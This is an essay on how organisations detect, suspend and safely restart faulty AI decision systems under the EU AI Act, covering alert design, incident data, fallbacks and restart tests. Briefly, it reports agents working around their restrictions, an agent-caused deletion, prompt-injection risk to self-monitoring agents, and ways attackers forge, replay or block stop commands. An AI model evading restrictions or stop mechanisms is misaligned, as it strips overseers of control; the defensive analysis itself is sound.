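A fixed deadline for suspending a system would be easier to enforce. Under the present wording, a company can decide for itself how long is reasonable, even when stopping the system loses it money. A deadline would also help staff, because a busy compliance team with 15 days to report and no set time to suspend may well put the report first. EU lawmakers set short limits elsewhere, such as one hour for removing terrorist content after an order and five seconds for alerts about algorithmic trading.

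The main difficulty is choosing the time limit. If 100 wrongful rejections were the most anyone would accept, the vendor in the example would have five days to stop its tool. A vendor that screened 50,000 women a day with the same gap would have 72 minutes. A 72-hour limit would be needlessly strict for the first vendor and would let the second wrongly reject 6,000 women. Companies might also treat the limit as permission to wait 72 hours, even where they could stop the tool in one minute, as a duty to act "immediately" would require.

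A rigid deadline could also force suspensions that do harm. A bank with no fallback might have to suspend lending over an alarm it had not had time to check. Since the deadline would have to be counted from some form of awareness, a short one would give companies another reason not to look for bias. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes matching the Act's controls to how severe and how uncertain a risk is, which is hard to reconcile with one deadline for every system.

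These objections are strong against a single time limit for all systems, but much weaker against a separate limit for each one. Every provider will need a plan for monitoring its system after sale, and the Commission must publish a template for that plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for hiring and credit. In the template, the Commission could ask for the longest exposure time the provider considers acceptable and the evidence behind it. An authority could then hold the provider to that figure. Providers would be tempted to choose generous limits, so authorities would need to compare similar products and reject the outliers.

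Daily penalties also put pressure on slow companies without setting a deadline. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to carry out a corrective order. The total grows with the delay, as the harm does, but the penalties can't begin until the AI Office has investigated and issued the order.

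## Designing the path from alert to safe restart

The AI Act requires employers and lenders to suspend a risky system but doesn't specify how quickly, so each organisation has to set its own deadline, the allowable delay. Detection, assessment, decision and suspension must all fit within it.

### Dividing the time among the steps

*Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (Kumar, 2026) divides such a deadline into four steps for AI models that help run mobile phone networks. A monitor measures performance (observation), a detector identifies a problem (decision), a message carries the order to the equipment (command), and the equipment switches to another model (actuation). All four steps must finish while a correction can still help. The standards plans Kumar reviewed provide for switching to a fallback but, like the AI Act, set no time limit for it.

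Kumar simulated a network cell in which conditions change just as a new AI controller takes over. He tested 150 controllers, with 20 runs each, and delayed only the corrective command. With no delay, returning to the trusted controller once performance dropped cut the total shortfall in service by 56%, and gradually reducing the new controller's influence cut it by 84%. With a delay of five control steps, the cuts were only 2% and 26%. A rollback that works perfectly can evidently achieve almost nothing if it comes late, but the percentages don't carry over to other systems because the cell is deliberately simple and a control step has no fixed length in seconds.

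An organisation can draw up its own time budget by first subtracting the delays it can't shorten from the total it can allow. Suppose the allowable delay is 60 minutes, the monitor needs 20 minutes of data to detect the fault, and the switch takes 5 minutes to act. That leaves 35 minutes, so if the organisation keeps 15 in reserve, its staff have 20 minutes to assess the alert and decide. If the monitor needed 45 minutes of data, only 10 minutes would remain, which is less than the reserve, so the organisation would need an automatic stop or a way to slow the harm.

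### Burn-rate alerts

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter in a handbook for reliability engineers, describes alerts that arrive sooner when harm accumulates faster. An organisation first sets an error budget, the number of errors it will accept over a period. If it wants 99.9% of decisions to be right over 30 days, the budget is 0.1% of those decisions. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the allowed rate. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three days.

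The alert threshold depends on how much of the budget the organisation will lose before it alerts someone. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so using 2% of the budget in one hour means a burn rate of 0.02 × 720, or 14.4. Google suggests these starting values:

| Long window | Short window | Budget used | Burn rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | 14.4 | Page someone now |
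| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | 6 | Page someone now |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | 3 | Open a ticket for the next working day |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | 1 | Open a ticket for the next working day |

Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* gives the same values for the two paging rules. The burn rate must exceed the threshold over both windows to trigger an alert. The long window filters out blips, and the short one ends the alert soon after the errors stop.

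Take a lender whose software makes 1,000 decisions an hour, with the same 99.9% target. Its budget is 720 wrong decisions a month. If there were no errors before the fault, the alert comes after

long window × threshold / burn rate

A fault that makes 5% of decisions wrong has a burn rate of 50, so the page comes after 60 × 14.4 / 50, or about 17 minutes.

| Share of decisions wrong | Burn rate | First alert | Wrong decisions by then | Whole budget used after |
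|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | Ticket after 36 hours | 72 | 15 days |
| 1% | 10 | Page after 3.6 hours | 36 | 3 days |
| 5% | 50 | Page after 17 minutes | 14 | 14.4 hours |
| 100% | 1,000 | Page after 52 seconds | 14 | 43 minutes |

The two fastest faults do the same harm before the alert, but staff then have about 14 hours to stop the 5% fault before it uses up the budget, and 42 minutes to stop the total failure. The alert should include the time remaining, so that whoever answers it knows whether to investigate the fault or stop it first.

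Google advises against the simpler rule of alerting only after errors have stayed high for a set time. In its example, every request fails for five minutes out of every ten. An alert that waits for ten continuous minutes of errors never goes off, although each burst uses almost 12% of the monthly error budget. Such a rule could miss an intermittent fault like Facebook's ranking error.

Burn-rate alerts work badly when a system makes few decisions. At 10 requests an hour and a 99.9% target, a single failure uses 13.9% of the month's error budget and pages someone immediately. Google suggests sending artificial requests through the system or monitoring several small services together, though combining them can hide the complete failure of one. For a hiring tool, the artificial requests could be invented applications with known correct results.

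The lender also has to know which decisions are wrong. If software can't identify them, staff can check a sample, but the decisions may take effect before they do. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns of this delay and recommends checking more decisions where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

### Fast alerts and slow repairs at Microsoft

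Good detection doesn't guarantee that harm stops quickly. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, examined all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. They measure time to detect and time to mitigate from the onset of the incident, and time to diagnose from detection. Time to mitigate therefore equals exposure time if the mitigation ended the harm.

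Monitors detected 115 of the incidents, or 74%, before a customer reported them. Yet a quarter of April's incidents took longer than about 32 hours to mitigate, and a quarter of May's took longer than about 49 hours. The monthly figures cover only mitigation, so they don't show how much of that time went to diagnosis and how much to repair.

Engineers resolved 44 incidents with a hotfix, an urgent change to code or settings. Ranganathan and colleagues found this the slowest remedy, because engineers must validate the change. Restarting machines or sending traffic elsewhere was quicker but resolved only 21 incidents. Engineers may use hotfixes for the hardest faults, so this isn't a fair comparison of the remedies.

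Another 75 incidents needed only monitoring, often because the fault cleared on its own. Most of the Microsoft incidents were timeouts, overloads and similar failures, and only about five involved invalid output from a badly configured model. They are weak evidence for waiting when a decision system goes wrong, because a rule that interprets income data incorrectly will keep doing so until someone corrects it, whereas an overloaded server may recover when traffic falls.

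### Severity levels and authority to stop

Microsoft's severity scale runs from 0, the most critical, to 4. Ranganathan and colleagues also describe a level 2.5, for incidents as serious as level 2 that engineers resolve during business hours. That label may help teams plan staffing, but it reflects the time of day as well as the harm.

For decision systems, a more useful scale would rank faults by how long remains before they reach the limit on harm. One possible version has three levels:

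| Level | Time left before the limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under an hour, or the next decision could do irreversible harm | Software stops the system, then pages staff |
| 2 | Under a day | Staff get a page and may stop the system themselves |
| 3 | A day or more | Staff get a ticket with a date by which they must clear the alert or stop the system |

The level should rise automatically as the deadline approaches. If Wells Fargo had set a limit of ten wrongful denials, its fault, which caused two a week, would have started at level 3 with a deadline five weeks away. Without a deadline, the ticket for such a fault could stay open for years.

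Each system needs a named person authorized to stop it, and a deputy for when that person is in a meeting or asleep. Written authority isn't enough if managers punish people for using it. EDPS describes software that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override the software, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

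It also matters who has the power to stop the system. EDPS cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in personnel and lending, in which employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A head of lending with sales targets should therefore not be the only person who can stop a lending tool. A risk analyst or complaints manager could also have that power.

An organisation can make some decisions before an incident. Kumar points to mobile networks, which can prepare a list of cells for a phone to move to and then choose one with a short command. The organisation can likewise test two or three fallbacks and have managers and lawyers approve them in advance, so that staff only have to choose one during an incident.

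Google's cloud outage of 12 June 2025 shows how long it can take to disable a faulty feature when no switch is ready. According to Google's report, reproduced by its customer Ventrata, engineers began assessing the fault within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The switch to disable the faulty part was ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere within 40, so about 30 of the 40 minutes came after the diagnosis. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* quotes Google as saying that the new feature had no feature flag, a setting that turns a function on or off without new code. An existing flag might have saved the 15 minutes engineers spent preparing the switch.

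If the named people can't decide in time, the default should be to pause, as in OpenAI's 30-minute rule. The time limit should come from the budget, which in the example above gives staff 20 minutes. The timer should start with the alert, even if nobody has opened it, and software should carry out the pause.

### Choosing what to suspend

The times in this comparison are rough expectations for an organisation that has prepared each option.

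| Type of suspension | How quickly it acts | What it breaks | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Seconds to minutes | Every decision, including the correct ones | People depend on the service hour by hour |
| One function disabled | Seconds to minutes | That function | Nobody knows which function is faulty |
| Rate limit | Seconds to minutes | Speed of service | Even a few wrong decisions are unacceptable |
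| Return to the previous version | Minutes to hours | Recent improvements and anything that relies on them | The fault is in the data, or is older than that version |
| Hand-over to staff | Minutes to begin, but a backlog can grow for days | Speed and consistency | Throughput is high |

Microsoft's engineers have used most of these. Apart from the rollbacks, Chen and colleagues found that engineers resolved 7.6% of severe AI incidents by adding or disabling a feature, 3.1% by restarting or rebuilding a component and 2.7% by moving traffic to a healthy one. When one customer's requests overloaded a service, engineers temporarily limited them, which let everyone else carry on as normal.

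Engineers improvised a fix in 22.4% of the severe AI incidents, compared with 54.7% of those in other cloud services. Incidents in AI services also took about 72% longer to resolve on average, though Microsoft doesn't disclose the hours. Chen and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the more complex repairs that AI services need, so a type of fix that is quick for ordinary software may not be quick for an AI model.

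An organisation can use these options one after another. For example, a fault that causes 1,000 wrong decisions an hour reaches a limit of 100 in six minutes. If software cuts throughput to a tenth after three minutes, the remaining 50 wrong decisions take 30 minutes instead of three. An engineer can use that time to find the faulty function and disable it, so the rest of the system can return to full speed.

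### Slowing the harm instead

In a staged release, engineers give a new version to a small share of users first. Google gives the example of a service that must work 99.999% of the time. If it fails completely, it uses up its monthly error budget in 26 seconds, before most alerts could reach anyone. If engineers release a faulty change to only 1% of users, the budget lasts 43 minutes.

A smaller release reduces the number of mistakes made after an alert, but not the number needed to detect a fault. Suppose the earlier system, which makes 1,000 decisions a second, has a fault that doubles its 1% error rate. If the faulty version handles only 1% of the traffic, it still makes about 35 extra mistakes before the alert, but over nearly six minutes instead of 3.5 seconds. A 30-minute assessment after the alert then adds about 180 extra mistakes instead of 18,000.

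The first stage must also run the part that might fail. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that the code behind the June outage went out region by region, but the faulty part never ran during that release because it needed a change in policy data to trigger it. When that change came two weeks later, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. Organisations should therefore release new data and settings in stages too, as Knight's reused flag suggests.

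A system can also slow harm by waiting before it takes an irreversible step. Suppose the lender in the first example had held each refusal for four hours before sending it. The rule went wrong at 09:00 and an engineer disabled it at 13:20. By then, only refusals made before 09:20 would have gone out, so 10 people would have received a wrongful refusal instead of 130, provided that disabling the rule also froze the queue of held refusals.

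Waiting disadvantages people who are correctly refused, because they learn later that they need to apply elsewhere. It also delays complaints, which may be the first sign of a fault. Waiting is best suited to steps where a delay of a few hours does far less harm than a mistake would, such as deleting a database, closing an account or selling a repossessed house.

### AIR: agents that respond to their own incidents

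When only seconds are available, software has to handle the incident. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, describe a system that adds incident response to AI agents. A developer writes each rule in three parts:

1. The trigger names the tool whose use should prompt a check.
2. The check describes an incident in ordinary language, such as a sensitive file copied into an unprotected folder.
3. The remedy says what to do, such as deleting the copy and looking for others.

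After each step, the agent compares the current situation with the relevant rules. If it finds an incident, it carries out the remedy and ends its original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all running GPT-5, and used tasks designed to lead to incidents.

| Agent's work | Incidents | Detected | Average time to check | Average time to respond |
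|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and running code | 567 | 96% | 6.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
| Handling objects in a simulated home | 143 | 100% | 8.6 seconds | 22.2 seconds |
| Using a web browser | 47 | 94% | 11.7 seconds | 25.9 seconds |

Checking and responding together took 17 to 38 seconds on average, far less than a person would need. Remedies written in advance also worked better than improvised ones. When agents had to improvise, their success rate fell from 92% to 81% in the simulated home and from 98% to 77% in the browser, and they took about 30% longer. The 98% excludes three browser incidents that AIR failed to detect. If they are included, AIR repaired 43 of 47, or 91%.

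AIR acts after the harmful step, so it can't undo everything. In 18 of the 25 categories of risky code, Xiao and colleagues didn't measure repair, because the harm was irreversible. For a deletion like the one in Cursor, AIR could only write a rule to prevent another. These rules seem to work on familiar tasks. When the researchers ran the same 100 coding tasks three times, incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none. That doesn't show how well the rules would work on different tasks.

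AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but the browser agent failed to complete 27 of its 35 and may have stopped before reaching a step that could have triggered a false alarm. The checks made safe tasks take 40–44% longer. Xiao and colleagues suggest running a smaller, faster model alongside the agent and pausing the agent briefly between steps so that the model can finish its check.

AIR relies on the agent to judge its own conduct, which is a serious weakness. An agent misled by a malicious web page would also be the one deciding whether anything has gone wrong. AIR would also protect poorly against agents that work around their restrictions, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A separate monitor should have the power to stop such agents.

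### Testing the repair before restarting

One person should be able to stop a system, but restarting it should require two, because a faulty repair can repeat the harm and there is usually time for a second opinion. EDPS describes two ways to organise this. The second person can review the first one's decision, or both can judge the evidence without knowing what the other thinks. Separate judgements suit a restart better, because a reviewer may find it hard to contradict a colleague who has spent all night on a repair.

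They should look at three tests:

1. The repaired system processes the cases it got wrong, and now gets them right.
2. It processes ordinary past cases, and any changed results have a good explanation.
3. It runs alongside the fallback on new cases, but its decisions don't take effect.

If all three go well, the system can take back a small share of real decisions. The lower the error rate staff want to confirm, the more decisions they need to check. If they check n randomly chosen decisions and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. With the same confidence, finding no errors in 300 decisions would put the rate below 1%, and finding none in 3,000 would put it below 0.1%. A lender that makes 1,000 decisions an hour could check 300 by returning a tenth of its decisions to the system for three hours and checking every one.

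Gradual restoration also protects the machines from overload. In Google's June outage, smaller regions recovered before a large one, where the restarting tasks overloaded the system, according to the report that Ventrata reproduced.

Meanwhile, staff have to find the people the fault affected. They need a record of each decision's time, inputs, result and software version. The search should start before the fault is thought to have begun and continue past the shutdown, in case the fault started earlier or some decisions were still in a queue. If the earliest wrong decision turns up on the first day searched, staff should look further back. Software should recalculate every decision if it can, because checking only a sample would leave some people's wrong results uncorrected.

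Drills show whether the whole path works. The EDPS recommends simulated anomalies to keep staff alert, and these should arrive through the normal alerts without warning. The organisation should time each step, up to the moment the last harmful decision would have gone out. It should also use the real switch during a quiet period, since a fallback that looks sound in the plan may fail under real traffic.

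As with the plant operators' drills, a few successes prove little. An organisation needs 14 in a row to be 95% confident that the path works at least four times in five. Most can't interrupt their staff that often, but they can test the automatic parts every night.

### When the stop fails or someone triggers it on purpose

Automatic stops are software and can fail when needed, as OpenAI's apparently did in September 2026. A second stop helps if it works differently. If each fails one time in 20 and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 400. But two stops that rely on the same monitor will both miss any fault the monitor can't detect. At least one stop should work without the monitor, for example by capping the number of refusals per hour.

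An attacker might also misuse the stop. Kumar describes several ways to do so in a mobile network:

- forge a command to switch to the fallback, which takes away the benefit of the AI model
- forge a command to switch to another model, which may be a worse one
- feed the monitor false data, so that the network issues a genuine command for a bad reason
- block a genuine command, so that a faulty model keeps running
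- record an old command and send it again later

The receiving system can reject forged and repeated commands if each carries proof of its sender and a number that is valid only once. These checks don't help if a command is blocked, so Kumar wants each device to be able to switch itself to a safe fallback when it loses contact. An attacker could then trigger the fallback by cutting the connection, so the fallback must be of little use to an attacker.

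Supplying false data is probably the easiest way to attack a decision system, because much of its data comes from outsiders. Suppose a platform turns off its moderation software whenever complaints about wrongful removals double. A group that wants to spread harmful posts could send thousands of false complaints. The platform should instead decide when to turn off the software by having its own staff check a random sample of removals. If the platform slows the spread of doubtful posts while the software is off, the group would gain much less even if it triggered a shutdown.

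These risks are a good reason not to stop every system automatically. A false stop of a welfare payment system could leave families without food, and an attacker might want to cause one. Where a tested fallback can take over, a false stop usually does little harm, and relying on a person who can't respond in time to fast harm seems riskier.

### A budget for three systems

All inputs in the following table are invented for illustration. The moderation software normally removes 1% of posts, and an update makes it remove another 1%, all of them lawful. The credit score has a coding error, and the hiring screen passes men more often than equally qualified women.

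| | Moderation classifier | Credit score | Hiring screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 1,000 posts a minute | 2,000 applications a day | 100 men and 100 women a month |
| Speed of harm | 10 wrongful removals a minute | 40 wrongful refusals a day | 4 women wrongly rejected a month |
| Limit on harm | 300 removals | 100 refusals | 20 rejections, and no job offers based on biased results |
| Allowable delay | 30 minutes | 60 hours | 28 days, when offers go out |
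| Detection | 5 minutes | 24 hours | 7 days |
| Assessment | 8 minutes | 4 hours | 5 days |
| Decision | 2 minutes | 1 hour | 1 day |
| Suspension | 1 minute | 1 hour | 1 day |
| Reserve | 14 minutes | 30 hours | 14 days |
| Who or what may stop it | The moderator on duty, or software if nobody clears the alert in 10 minutes | The risk analyst on call, or software if nobody clears the alert in 5 hours | A named personnel manager; offers stay on hold if time runs out |
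| Fallback | The previous version | Approvals go ahead, and staff review refusals using another bureau's score | Staff read every application |
| Restart test | Staff check 300 removals on a tenth of traffic and find no new kind of error | Two separate calculations agree on 300 files and on every known error | 500 new pairs of test applications show no pattern by sex |

Each detection time depends on a different method. The moderation monitor tracks the removal rate and needs about 4,700 posts to detect a doubling, with a false alarm about every 69 days. The lender recalculates 200 random applications each night with separate software. If the fault causes 2% of applicants to be wrongly refused, each night's sample has a 98% chance of including at least one of them.

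The gap would take more than a year to show up in hiring results, so each week the employer submits 500 pairs of invented applications that differ only in details linked to sex. If those details cause the gap, the two applications should get different results in at least 20 pairs. The limit of 20 rejections would give the employer five months to act, but the job offers go out sooner, so the deadline is the date of the offers.

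If each step takes its full time, the platform wrongly removes 160 posts, the lender wrongly refuses 50 people and the employer wrongly rejects about two women. The moderation plan works only if the fault is roughly the expected size. If the update removed an extra 10% of posts, the platform would reach its limit in three minutes, while the moderator was still assessing the alert. The monitor would detect a jump that large in about 16 seconds, so the platform needs a second rule that immediately restores the previous version if the removal rate passes, say, 5%.
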